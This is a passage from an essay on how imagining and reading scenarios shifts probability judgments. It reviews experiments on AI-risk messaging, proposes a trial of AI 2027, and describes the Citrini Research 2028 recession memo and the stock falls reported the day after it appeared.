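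Sherman and colleagues tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely even when the event is hard to picture. They described a disease to students and had some of them imagine catching it. When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, students who imagined catching the disease thought they were more likely to get it than those who only read about it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining the disease made it seem less likely. The students apparently took their difficulty in imagining the disease as a sign that they wouldn't get it.

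This result could matter a lot for AI, because some of the proposed dangers are much harder to picture than others. Robots and engineered plagues are easy to imagine. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe has no single event to picture, so a reader who tries and fails to imagine it might end up less worried. A writer who wants readers to take that danger seriously could do better to tell a concrete story about one town or ministry than to ask them to imagine the whole process. But readers may then judge the danger by that example.

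People seem to rely less on how easily something comes to mind when they think the subject concerns them. *Constructing perceptions of vulnerability* describes an experiment in which people recalled either three habits that raised their risk of heart disease, which was easy, or eight, which was hard. People who didn't consider heart disease relevant to themselves felt more vulnerable after recalling three, even though eight risky habits should be more alarming. Those who did consider it relevant paid attention to what they had recalled rather than how easily it came. Someone who thinks AI has nothing to do with her life may therefore be more easily swayed by a vivid scenario than someone whose job depends on it.

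### Assuming the story is true

Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident in it. He proposed a different reason for this effect. To do the task, people have to temporarily assume that the possibility is true and see how well it accounts for what they know. As they do this, they interpret evidence in its favour, look for more evidence that supports it, and pay less attention to other possibilities.

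Koehler argues that any task that makes people treat a claim as true increases their confidence in it. Reading a scenario is such a task, since following the plot of *AI 2027* requires temporarily accepting that OpenBrain exists and AI research is accelerating. A reader who argues with every paragraph should therefore be less affected than one who is absorbed in the story.

Koehler's account also suggests a remedy in making people work through a different possibility. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes an experiment by Anderson (1982) that used invented data on whether risk-taking firefighters do their job better. After examining the data, some people explained why risk-takers would be better firefighters, and others explained why they would be worse. They then learned that the data were fictional. Those who had written only one explanation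 still tended to believe in the relationship they had explained. Writing a second explanation for the opposite relationship weakened this belief considerably, though some preference for the first remained.

The second explanation doesn't have to be the exact opposite of the first. Hirt and Markman (1995) asked people to predict sports results and found that thinking about any plausible alternative could make them reconsider. An implausible one did not have the same effect.

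This is a good argument for publishing more than one scenario, but the scenarios have to differ on the point in dispute. Only one of the two endings of *AI 2027* leads to extinction, but superintelligence arrives rapidly in both. If Koehler is right, someone who reads the second ending might become less certain of catastrophe but more certain of superintelligence, because she has assumed it twice. A scenario in which progress stalls would be a better check on that belief.

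Litchfield and Fan also found a drawback to multiple explanations in their own experiments, where people explained thefts by employees of a burger chain. Those who wrote several explanations were more willing to delay action and look for information, but having several good explanations could also make people feel that they already knew enough. Someone who reads five well-written AI futures might likewise think she has covered the possibilities, even if all five share an assumption.

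### Support theory

Scenarios also divide a broad outcome into specific ones. According to support theory (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give the same event different probabilities when it is described differently. "An AI disaster" and "an AI disaster caused by misuse, by an accident or by loss of control" might cover the same futures, but the second brings more reasons to mind and so may seem more likely.

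The theory gives every description a level of support, s, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A against its alternative B is then

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a reader's support for "an AI disaster" is 2 and her support for "no disaster" is 8. Her judged probability of a disaster is 2/(2 + 8), or 20 percent. She then considers misuse, accidents and loss of control separately, and finds support of 1, 1 and 1.5, for a total of 3.5. The probability rises to 3.5/(3.5 + 8), or about 30 percent, because she had overlooked some of the ways a disaster could happen, even though she has learned no new facts. If she also divided "no disaster" into parts, her estimate would probably fall again.

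Many experiments fit this pattern. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) cite studies in which listing the ways a patient might survive made survival seem more likely, and others with similar results for product failures, financial audits and trial verdicts. But they also mention that naming only a few examples from a broad category can make the category seem less likely, because people think about those examples and forget the rest.

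Support theory also explains how a set of scenarios can lead someone to probabilities that can't all be right. If she compares each detailed future with a vague "everything else", she may overestimate every one of them. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one.

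The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, were the most affected. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, were more inclined to dismiss any scenario that didn't fit it. This is surprising because foxes were the better forecasters in Tetlock's other tests. Their willingness to see how something might happen usually helped them, but it became a weakness when they were given one detailed scenario after another.

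A reader can make her probabilities add up to 100 percent by dividing each one by their sum. If she gives three futures 40, 50 and 60 percent, the total is 150 percent, and the corrected figures are about 27, 33 and 40 percent. This works only if the three futures cover everything that could happen. It also reduces every probability by the same proportion, even though one story may have been much more persuasive than the others.

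### When more causes make an outcome seem less likely

Attaching a probability to each scenario can produce the opposite error. Karmarkar and Kupor told 376 people that everyone had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read that a single kind of flea was responsible. Another read a list of seven kinds, and a third saw the same list with a probability for each, adding up to 58 percent. All the participants then marked how likely the infection was on a line without numbers, and the researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 100.

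| What people read besides the 58 percent total | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea | 56 |
| Seven kinds, without probabilities | 61 |
| Seven kinds, each with its probability | 48 |

The list alone made the infection seem more likely, as support theory predicts. Including the small probabilities in the list made the infection seem less likely, even though everyone had read the correct total. In another experiment, people thought a headache was less likely when they read that a drug caused one in 70.001 percent of patients through two proteins than when they read that it caused one in 70 percent through a single protein. Karmarkar and Kupor believe that small numbers make people think of how the outcome might fail to happen, and that people combine these impressions in a way that is closer to averaging than adding.

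Suppose a research group describes five separate routes to an AI catastrophe and gives each a 3 percent chance. If no two can happen together, their combined probability is 15 percent, but readers may get the impression that the risk is closer to 3 percent. Without the numbers, the same stories might make a catastrophe seem more likely than 15 percent. These are guesses based on experiments about fleas and headaches, in which people rated how likely something felt and had nothing at stake. They are a reason to test how readers understand a set of scenarios before assuming that numbers will make it clearer.

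### When scenarios improve a judgment

A scenario that raises someone's estimate makes it less accurate only if the estimate was already about right or too high. People often start out too sure of what will happen. When asked for a range they are 90 percent certain contains the right answer, they usually give one that is too narrow. Paul Schoemaker (1993), who studied scenario planning in business, found that working with several scenarios led people to widen their ranges.

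For example, an investor may be 90 percent sure that AGI will arrive between 2035 and 2045. After reading one scenario in which AI research speeds up and another in which it stalls, she widens her range to between 2029 and 2070. The scenarios can improve her judgment even if neither is likely, because they show her that she had ruled out too much. But someone who already had a sensible range could end up with one too wide to be useful.

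Imagination can also help people understand a number they already have. During the coronavirus pandemic, researchers gave people facts about the risk of infection and had them imagine the consequences. According to MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, this helped people understand the danger better. In a related study by some of the same researchers, imagining a personal scenario raised perceived risk specifically among older adults, for whom the virus was more dangerous. The facts gave people something to check their imagination against, but nobody has comparable data on AI takeover.

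Scenario planning is less well studied than its popularity suggests. In 2007, Litchfield and Fan wrote that rigorous studies of it were scarce, though they reported a general view among academics and practitioners that it could motivate managers to consider alternatives. Schoemaker's result supports using several contrasting scenarios, but it doesn't show that a single vivid one has the same benefit.

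### Multiplying the steps

A catastrophe can be much more likely than any one scenario that leads to it, because other scenarios can lead to it too. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the steps before it, the conjunction rule gives the whole scenario about an 11 percent chance. Someone who does this calculation may wrongly conclude that the chance of catastrophe is also only 11 percent. If there were twenty mutually exclusive routes to the same catastrophe, each with a 1 percent chance, the catastrophe would have a 20 percent chance.

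Hopeful scenarios can make people too confident, just as frightening ones can make them too afraid. Tversky and Kahneman noticed that a story about a careful plan succeeding seems more probable than it should, because each step is likely and each of the many ways the plan could fail looks unlikely. The plan in *AI 2040*, for instance, works only if the treaty holds, the inspectors find nearly all the chips, and the alignment research succeeds. If such a plan had ten essential parts, each with a 95 percent chance of working given the ones before, it would still fail about 40 percent of the time.

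A critic can avoid the problem of other routes by listing only steps that every route must include. Multiplying the probabilities of those steps then gives the probability of the outcome itself, provided the list and the probabilities are right. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver used this approach to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at roughly 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that the estimate was wrong, but the method makes it easy to underestimate the probability of an outcome.

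Yudkowsky, who had warned futurists about adding details, called this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. One of its three common causes is forgetting that each probability should assume success at all the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived two stages he was expected to fail is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the next should go up. If Trump's chances had been 50 percent at each of the first two stages and 80 percent at each of the other four, the result would have been 10 percent instead of 2.

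People also treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, but China might have built a similar system without the theft. Finally, people hesitate to give any uncertain step 98 or 99 percent, so they write 90 to be safe. Doing this for ten steps that each deserve 99 percent lowers their combined probability from about 90 percent to about 35. A critic can therefore lower the estimate by listing more steps, even without finding a new reason for doubt.

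People are more likely to overestimate the chance of an outcome when they have read one absorbing story about it, learned its causes from that story, and not worked through an alternative. They are more likely to underestimate it when they have divided the outcome into many stages, judged each one separately, and not looked for ways it could happen without them. Neither error depends on whether the person fears AI. An optimist may read a story about curing disease and overestimate the chance of it happening, while a pessimist may multiply the probabilities of too many conditions for a treaty and give up on it too soon.

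It helps to ask of each step in a story whether the outcome could still happen without it. In the story about the unstaffed electricity grid, the company could have closed its control room without the heatwave, perhaps to save money. The probability of an unstaffed grid therefore includes cases without a heatwave, which the probability of the story leaves out. If the forecaster who gave an unstaffed grid 15 percent raises that to 40 percent after reading the story, she should be able to say what she learned from it. She could also write a story of the same length in which the regulator refuses, and see whether she still believes the 40 percent.

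## Have AI scenarios been shown to change what people think about AI risk?

The classic experiments on imagination used elections, sports and diseases, and research on AI is newer. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to read a full-length AI scenario such as *AI 2027*, or to read one ending instead of two. Researchers have tested simpler material, including headlines, news articles, dates and short excerpts, and some of it changed what people thought about AI, usually slightly. The most detailed evidence on whole scenarios comes from two experiments about science funding and satellites, in which participants helped write the stories.

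Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except what they read, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text is probably the reason. Several of these studies measure the difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the comparison group to above about 58 percent of it, and an effect of 0.5 to above about 69 percent.

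### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

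The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but this rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some differences by chance.

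In the capability question, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem. Someone can believe that AI is capable of killing everyone and still think it very unlikely to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question mixed different judgments, so they later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. But when they describe how existential headlines affected views of existential danger, the effects all concern capability, so the study is weak evidence that the headlines changed how likely people thought that danger was.

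The results give little support to the complaint that existential headlines distract people from present harms. In the first experiment, the headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms too. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. People still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes.

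Hoes concludes, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. This seems right about survey answers, since someone can raise her ratings of every concern at once. But the complaint that long-term risks distract from present problems is partly about parliaments, and a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose which concerns to address.

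A headline also lacks most elements of a scenario, such as causes and a sequence of events. Someone who reads only that AI may destroy humanity has no account to follow or to find surprisingly plausible.

### Articles and appeals

Another experiment, run in May 2024 with about 3,000 American adults, used mock news articles of just over 400 words. One described how AI could benefit jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other described how it could harm them. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article on harms lowered people's opinion of AI's future impact by 0.80 points, and the article on benefits raised it by 0.40. The article on harms also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21.

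These effects are larger than those of the headlines. A change of 0.80 is about 13 percent of the range of a seven-point scale, while 0.28 is 7 percent of the range of a five-point scale. But the survey asked about the same areas the articles had just covered, so some people may have been repeating what they had read. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so its hasty respondents stayed in. Each article argued for or against AI by listing its effects, and neither was a scenario.

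A text can make people more afraid without making them more willing to act. In a study of 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about existential risk raised perceived risk the most, but hopeful messages increased support for regulation the most, partly because they persuaded people that regulation could work. If stories have the same effect, the less frightening slowdown ending of *AI 2027* might win more support for regulation than the race ending.

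*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to find out which had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants public pressure for AI regulation. The study aimed to find messages that would create that pressure, not to measure how dangerous people think AI is. Its result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since a message can convince people that AI is dangerous and still leave them with no idea what to do about it.

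Trippenbach and colleagues also think that *AI 2027* has less effect on the public than it might, because people underestimate exponential growth and so find the story unrealistic. They infer this from research on how people misjudge growth in general, not from a study of people who read the scenario. They acknowledge a counterexample in *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they believe did change public opinion. They attribute the difference to memory, since many viewers in 1983 remembered bombed cities from the Second World War and nobody remembers an AI takeover. Another possible explanation is that a film shows particular people in danger. A good scenario can do this too, but a warning about extinction usually doesn't.

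### Does an earlier date cause more worry?

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Participants read a short passage in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The passage gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and was otherwise the same. A control group received no date.

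Only the group that read about 2060 became significantly more worried about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang found a modest increase in worry when they combined the three dates. The dates made little difference to when people expected job losses, or to their support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found disruption in 2060 more credible than imminent disruption.

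That explanation is plausible but uncertain. A significant increase in only one of the three groups doesn't establish that the groups differ, and people given early dates were not significantly more alarmed than people given late ones. UC Merced also reports, without giving effect sizes, that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the result for 2060. The safest conclusion is that changing the date had little effect. People might react differently to a near date today, having seen two more years of AI progress.

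If the result holds for longer texts, moving the events of *AI 2027* to 2035 might not calm readers much. But a date affects more in a story than in a passage like this one, because it determines which politicians are in office and how old the reader's children will be.

### Experts and an excerpt

The closest thing to a randomised test of an AI scenario is a small study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) In the study, 111 people with training or experience in machine learning rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a randomly chosen text that took less than five minutes.

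One of the four texts was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. Two others were a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a warning about technology in general by Bill Joy. The fourth was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI. It served as a baseline because it did not mention AGI or extinction.

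After reading the texts, people were slightly more concerned about AI risk, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Readers found Russell's argument the most convincing. Field suggests that experts hold stable worldviews, in which AI is either a tool people control or an agent they can't control, and that a short text rarely changes them. Some readers were certainly resistant. When asked what was wrong with the text, one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

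The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only effects of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is larger than almost any effect in this field. Asking the same people before and after makes smaller effects detectable, but not the small changes that other studies have found. The participants were also a self-selected tenth of the 1,090 people Field had emailed, and experts who already know the arguments may be less likely to change their views than the general public.

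*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter scenarios, of a sentence or two each. The researchers showed 960 Americans one of 24 situations involving a fictional chatbot called Waso. Half read only about someone using it, for example to ask for nut-free recipes before cooking for a friend with an allergy. The other half also read what went wrong, in this case that the recipe included a cereal containing nuts. People tended to name the same risks either way, so reading about the use alone was enough to suggest them.

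The study can't show whether describing a failure makes it seem more likely, because the two groups rated different events. People who read only about the use had to imagine a failure and rate its chance, while the others rated the chance of the failure described to them. This wasn't a fault for Li and colleagues' purpose, since they designed the survey to measure awareness of risks. The study does suggest that readers may imagine the danger themselves when the setting is familiar, which would be much harder with a story about superintelligence.

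### Writing a scenario about oneself

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a scenario can change people's attitudes, though neither of its two experiments was about AI risk. The paper introduces a system that helps someone write a story about her own life in a possible future. She first answers questions about her circumstances. One AI component uses her answers to write an opening, a second predicts how that future would affect her, and a third turns both into a plot. She then continues the story for six or seven minutes, while a fourth component suggests a few words whenever she pauses, which she can accept or ignore.

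The first experiment had 1,007 participants. One group used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. One comparison group read a fixed story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. Another used the same system to write about an unrelated topic, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. The second experiment had 894 participants and the same design. People wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day, and the fixed story was a scenario from a NATO workshop about such an attack.

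| Effect of co-writing, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the fixed story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the fixed story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Co-writing made both problems feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed attitudes about satellites much more than attitudes about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had firmer opinions about science funding. Science funding had received about thirty times as much news coverage as satellites over two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in attitudes to it. In the science funding experiment, people who knew little about the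 subject changed their attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with readers of the fixed story, while the rest hardly changed theirs.

The policy questions also differed between the experiments. The first experiment used only two, one of which was how much American science had benefited the respondent over the past decade. A story about a long wait for a doctor might not change that answer even if it made someone want to restore the grants. The second experiment used seven questions about the importance of satellite security, spending on it and voting against cuts. Some of the difference in results between the two topics could therefore come from the questions used.

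AI risk could resemble either topic. AI has been in the news constantly, which suggests that people's opinions will be hard to change. But few people are likely to have a settled view on how two governments should inspect each other's data centres, so a scenario might have more influence on questions like that.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the effect of the fixed stories, which matters because *AI 2027* and most other scenarios are also the same for every reader. Co-writing about satellites raised closeness by 0.90 over unrelated writing and by 0.38 over the fixed story, so the fixed story raised closeness by about 0.52 over unrelated writing. The same subtraction gives about 0.44 for science funding. For policy attitudes, it gives 0.13 for satellites and −0.06 for science funding. On these figures, a well-made fixed story can make a problem feel much closer while barely changing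 policy views.

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked people whether they could imagine the effects of an attack and whether the subject felt relevant to their lives, but did not ask how likely they thought an attack was.

It's also unclear which part of the system caused the effect. Participants who used it got a story about themselves, wrote some of it, and had help from an AI system, and the experiments don't test these separately. In the science experiment, the fixed story was about someone else's success, while the co-written one was about a disappointment for the participant. The satellite experiment is the fairer comparison because both stories were about the same kind of attack.

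### Narrative transportation

Psychologists call immersion in a story "narrative transportation." A transported reader pictures the scene, follows one event to the next, and argues less with the text than with an essay making the same point. Writers can encourage transportation by connecting the story to the reader's life, starting from plausible circumstances, and keeping cause and effect coherent. Scott Alexander was enlisted to make the material in *AI 2027* more engaging, presumably to produce something like this effect.

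The As-If Machine follows the same principles, so one might expect immersion to explain its effect on attitudes. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that closeness explained more. They combined the two experiments and compared people who had co-written a story with people who had read a fixed one. They then divided the effect on attitudes according to the route it might have taken:

- Through closeness alone: 0.15.
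- Through closeness, which then increased immersion: 0.05.
- Through immersion alone: 0.00.

Together these routes account for 59 percent of the total effect. Co-writing does not seem to have immersed people more than reading did, except by making the subject feel closer. If that is right, readers could find a scenario gripping but enjoy it as a story about other people, so that it has little influence on what they want done.

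This analysis depends on assumptions that the experiments could not test. The researchers randomly assigned people to write or read, but they couldn't randomly assign closeness or immersion, and they measured everything in one sitting. People who already cared about satellites may have reported more closeness and more support for spending without one causing the other. The researchers also assumed that closeness leads to immersion, but immersion could instead lead to closeness.

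Participants' comments show that concrete details can help or hurt a story. The 14-month wait in the science story was the second most common reason people gave both for the story working and for it failing. Some could picture the wait, while others thought it was absurdly long or doubted that grant cuts would cause it. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Added details made events seem more likely in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, but these comments suggest that a detail can also give a sceptical reader something specific to reject.

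Some people became so absorbed in their own difficulties that they stopped thinking about policy. About 13 percent of the complaints about the science story were of this kind. A scenario about an AI takeover set in the reader's own street might have the same weakness, since it could lead her to think about where she would hide instead of what Congress should have done.

### Before and after, without a control group

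The largest reported shifts in opinion come from the studies that provide the weakest evidence about causes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes, arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. The audience therefore heard an argument and a discussion rather than a scenario.

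Assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, the audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 percent before the event to 56.9 percent afterwards. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, while the ten self-described experts lowered theirs by 4, although only two of them changed their answers.

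These people chose to attend an evening event for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their starting estimate of about 50 percent was ten times the median of 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The attendees may have been unusually open to the argument, so we can't infer from their 6-point change how far a random group of Americans would move.

The average increase of 6.4 points also covers only the 89 people who completed both surveys. About 180 people attended, and 129 answered the first survey. If the 40 who did not complete the second had not changed their minds, the average increase among the 129 would have been about 4.4 points. If each of the 40 had lowered their estimate by 10 points, perhaps because they found the talk unconvincing and left early, the average increase would have been only 1.3 points.

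Even with a complete and representative audience, the study would need a control group. People who answer the same question twice within about an hour can change their answer because they have had time to think about it. Audience members may also have wanted to give the answer the speaker's side hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. Or they may have started to take the condition about "unimpeded" development more seriously, which would raise their estimate without changing how dangerous they thought the real future was. A second audience could have answered the same surveys before and after a talk on another subject. The difference between the two audiences' changes would be a much better estimate of the effect of Soares and Kestin's discussion.

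Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Soares also had a stake in the result because he was the speaker and a co-author of the book. It is harder to explain away the finding that newcomers changed their estimates more than people who knew the subject well, even though all the familiarity groups began with similar estimates. Social pressure could produce that pattern if newcomers were more eager to agree, but so could learning, since people who already knew the arguments had less to learn. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar difference in experiments that did have control groups.

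Asking people whether they have changed their minds provides even weaker evidence. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79 percent of respondents said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after about three minutes of educational material. People who have just read a warning can easily guess what answer the researcher wants, and they may misremember how concerned they were before.

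### The missing trial

A proper test of *AI 2027* would need at least six groups, with chance deciding who joined which.

| Group | What people would read |
|---|---|
| 1 | The shared opening and the race ending |
| 2 | The shared opening and the slowdown ending |
| 3 | The shared opening and both endings, in random order |
| 4 | An essay making the same claims about AI, without a story |
| 5 | A scenario in which AI progress stalls |
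| 6 | A scenario about another subject |

Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show the effect of adding a hopeful ending. Group 1 would need unrelated reading of the same length as that ending, so that extra reading time couldn't explain the difference. Comparing groups 1 and 4 would test whether the story adds anything to the effect of its arguments. Group 5 would show whether reading about any detailed AI future makes people expect a similar one, and group 6 would provide the baseline.

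All participants should answer the same questions, unlike those in Li and colleagues' study. They should separately rate each part of perceived risk, including the probability of a catastrophe by a given year, its severity, how much it worries them and how close it feels. They should also estimate the probability of superintelligence by the same year. If Koehler is right about explanation, adding the second ending could make readers think extinction is less likely but superintelligence more likely, and questions about extinction alone would miss the second change.

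In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 people evaluated one future in which society failed to act on climate change and another in which it succeeded. Those who had read personalised letters from the future felt worse about the failed future and better about the successful one than a control group did, but they also thought the successful one was less likely. Readers of both endings of *AI 2027* might similarly come to want the slowdown more but expect it less. Researchers could not detect this pattern with a single question about "concern".

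The trial would have to be large. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.36, like the one on closeness in the science experiment, takes about 120 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.16, like the one on attitudes in the same experiment, takes about 610 per group, and detecting an effect of 0.10 takes about 1,570. Six groups of 1,570 would total 9,420 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

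Many people would not finish *AI 2027*, because it is much longer than five headlines. The researchers should still include everyone assigned to it in the analysis, since the people who give up are probably those who find it least convincing. If 40 percent finish, and the scenario has an effect of 0.25 on them and none on the others, the average effect falls to 0.10, which is a good reason to plan for the larger sample. The researchers should also question people again after three months, because *The As-If Machine* measured attitudes immediately after the writing, when any effect is likely to be strongest.

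Such a trial would measure how much readers' judgments changed, but not whether they became more accurate, since nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe. The researchers could partly get around this by also asking readers to forecast things that will be known within a year, such as how well AI systems will do on a particular test or whether a government will pass a particular law. If readers of the scenario forecast these better than readers of the essay, they would have learned something about the near future from the scenario. If they were more confident but no more accurate, the scenario would have made their judgment worse.

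## What happened when AI scenarios reached the press, markets and governments?

Published scenarios mostly reach people, including some who manage money or make laws, through headlines, summaries and colleagues, whereas people in an experiment read what researchers choose and are questioned straight afterwards. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a story about an economic collapse and said that it wasn't a prediction. Journalists called it one anyway, and some blamed it for a fall in share prices. *AI 2027* did call itself a forecast, but many readers thought it predicted AGI in 2027 with far more confidence than it did.

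### The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis

Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Sunday 22 February, after the investor Alap Shah suggested the idea. It is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, in which American unemployment has just reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak. In the preface to the memo, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), the firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to explore a possibility that investors had neglected.

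In the scenario, the trouble starts because AI works better than expected. AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks on their own, become so good at writing software that companies can build their own instead of renting it. Employers lay off office workers, and profits and share prices rise. The people who lost their jobs then spend less, so companies that sell to consumers earn less. Those companies protect their profits by replacing more of their staff with AI, which reduces spending further.

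In Citrini Research's scenario, companies keep buying AI during a recession, when falling sales would usually make them cut investment. They pay for it with money they used to spend on wages. For example, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI switches to $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples, though its total spending falls from $105 million to $90 million. AI developers therefore keep growing during the recession, and their products keep improving.

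In the memo, losing office jobs does so much damage because white-collar workers hold half of all jobs but account for about three quarters of discretionary spending. A 2 percent fall in their employment therefore cuts that spending by 3 to 4 percent. Software companies then default on their loans. Life insurers own many of those loans, and a crash follows in November 2027. By mid-2028 investors are starting to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market, because people with excellent credit borrowed against salaries they no longer earn.

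Citrini Research's memo names the companies that lose business in its scenario. AI shopping agents compare every price and don't choose out of habit, so the delivery company DoorDash can't rely on being the app a hungry person opens first. The agents also avoid the 2 to 3 percent fee on card payments, which hurts Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Capital One. These details probably made the memo more influential than a general warning about jobs, since an investor could turn them into a list of shares to sell.

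The scenario ends back in February 2026, where its authors write that the feedback loops haven't begun and some of the events won't happen, but that they are certain machine intelligence will keep accelerating. That last claim is a forecast, and Shah made another in an interview. According to Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?*, he predicted that AI could reduce white-collar employment by 5 percent over the next 18 months. If white-collar workers hold half of all jobs, this would add at most about 2.5 percentage points to unemployment, which was then a little over 4 percent. Shah's prediction was therefore much milder than the scenario.

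Headline writers often presented scenarios as predictions. In the headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026), the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by June 2028, as though the firm had set a target. Even an article about the case against Citrini's memo, IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*, used the word "prediction", which the memo's authors had rejected.

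### What happened to share prices?

On Monday 23 February, the first trading day after the memo came out, the S&P 500 closed down 1 percent, the Nasdaq composite 1.1 percent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7 percent, or 822 points, according to the Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026). Software shares fell 3.82 percent, according to *With his tariff plan in tatters* (Edwards, 2026), and the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect prices to swing, rose 10 percent.

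Some companies' shares did much worse. Jaupi reports the falls for card companies in *Credit Card Stocks Fall After Citrini AI Report*, relying on figures from a post on X. TRT Haber's Turkish report, *Yapay Zeka'nın geleceği raporu, finans devlerinin hisselerini vurdu*, gives the fall for DoorDash.

| Company | Fall on 23 February | Named in the memo? | Other news that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | About 8% | Yes | – |
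| American Express | 7.9% | Yes | – |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes | – |
| Mastercard | 6.3% | Yes | – |
| Visa | 4.4% | Yes | – |
| Novo Nordisk (US-traded shares) | 16.4% | No | Disappointing results from a drug trial |
| IBM | 13.2% | No | Anthropic described a way to update old IBM systems |
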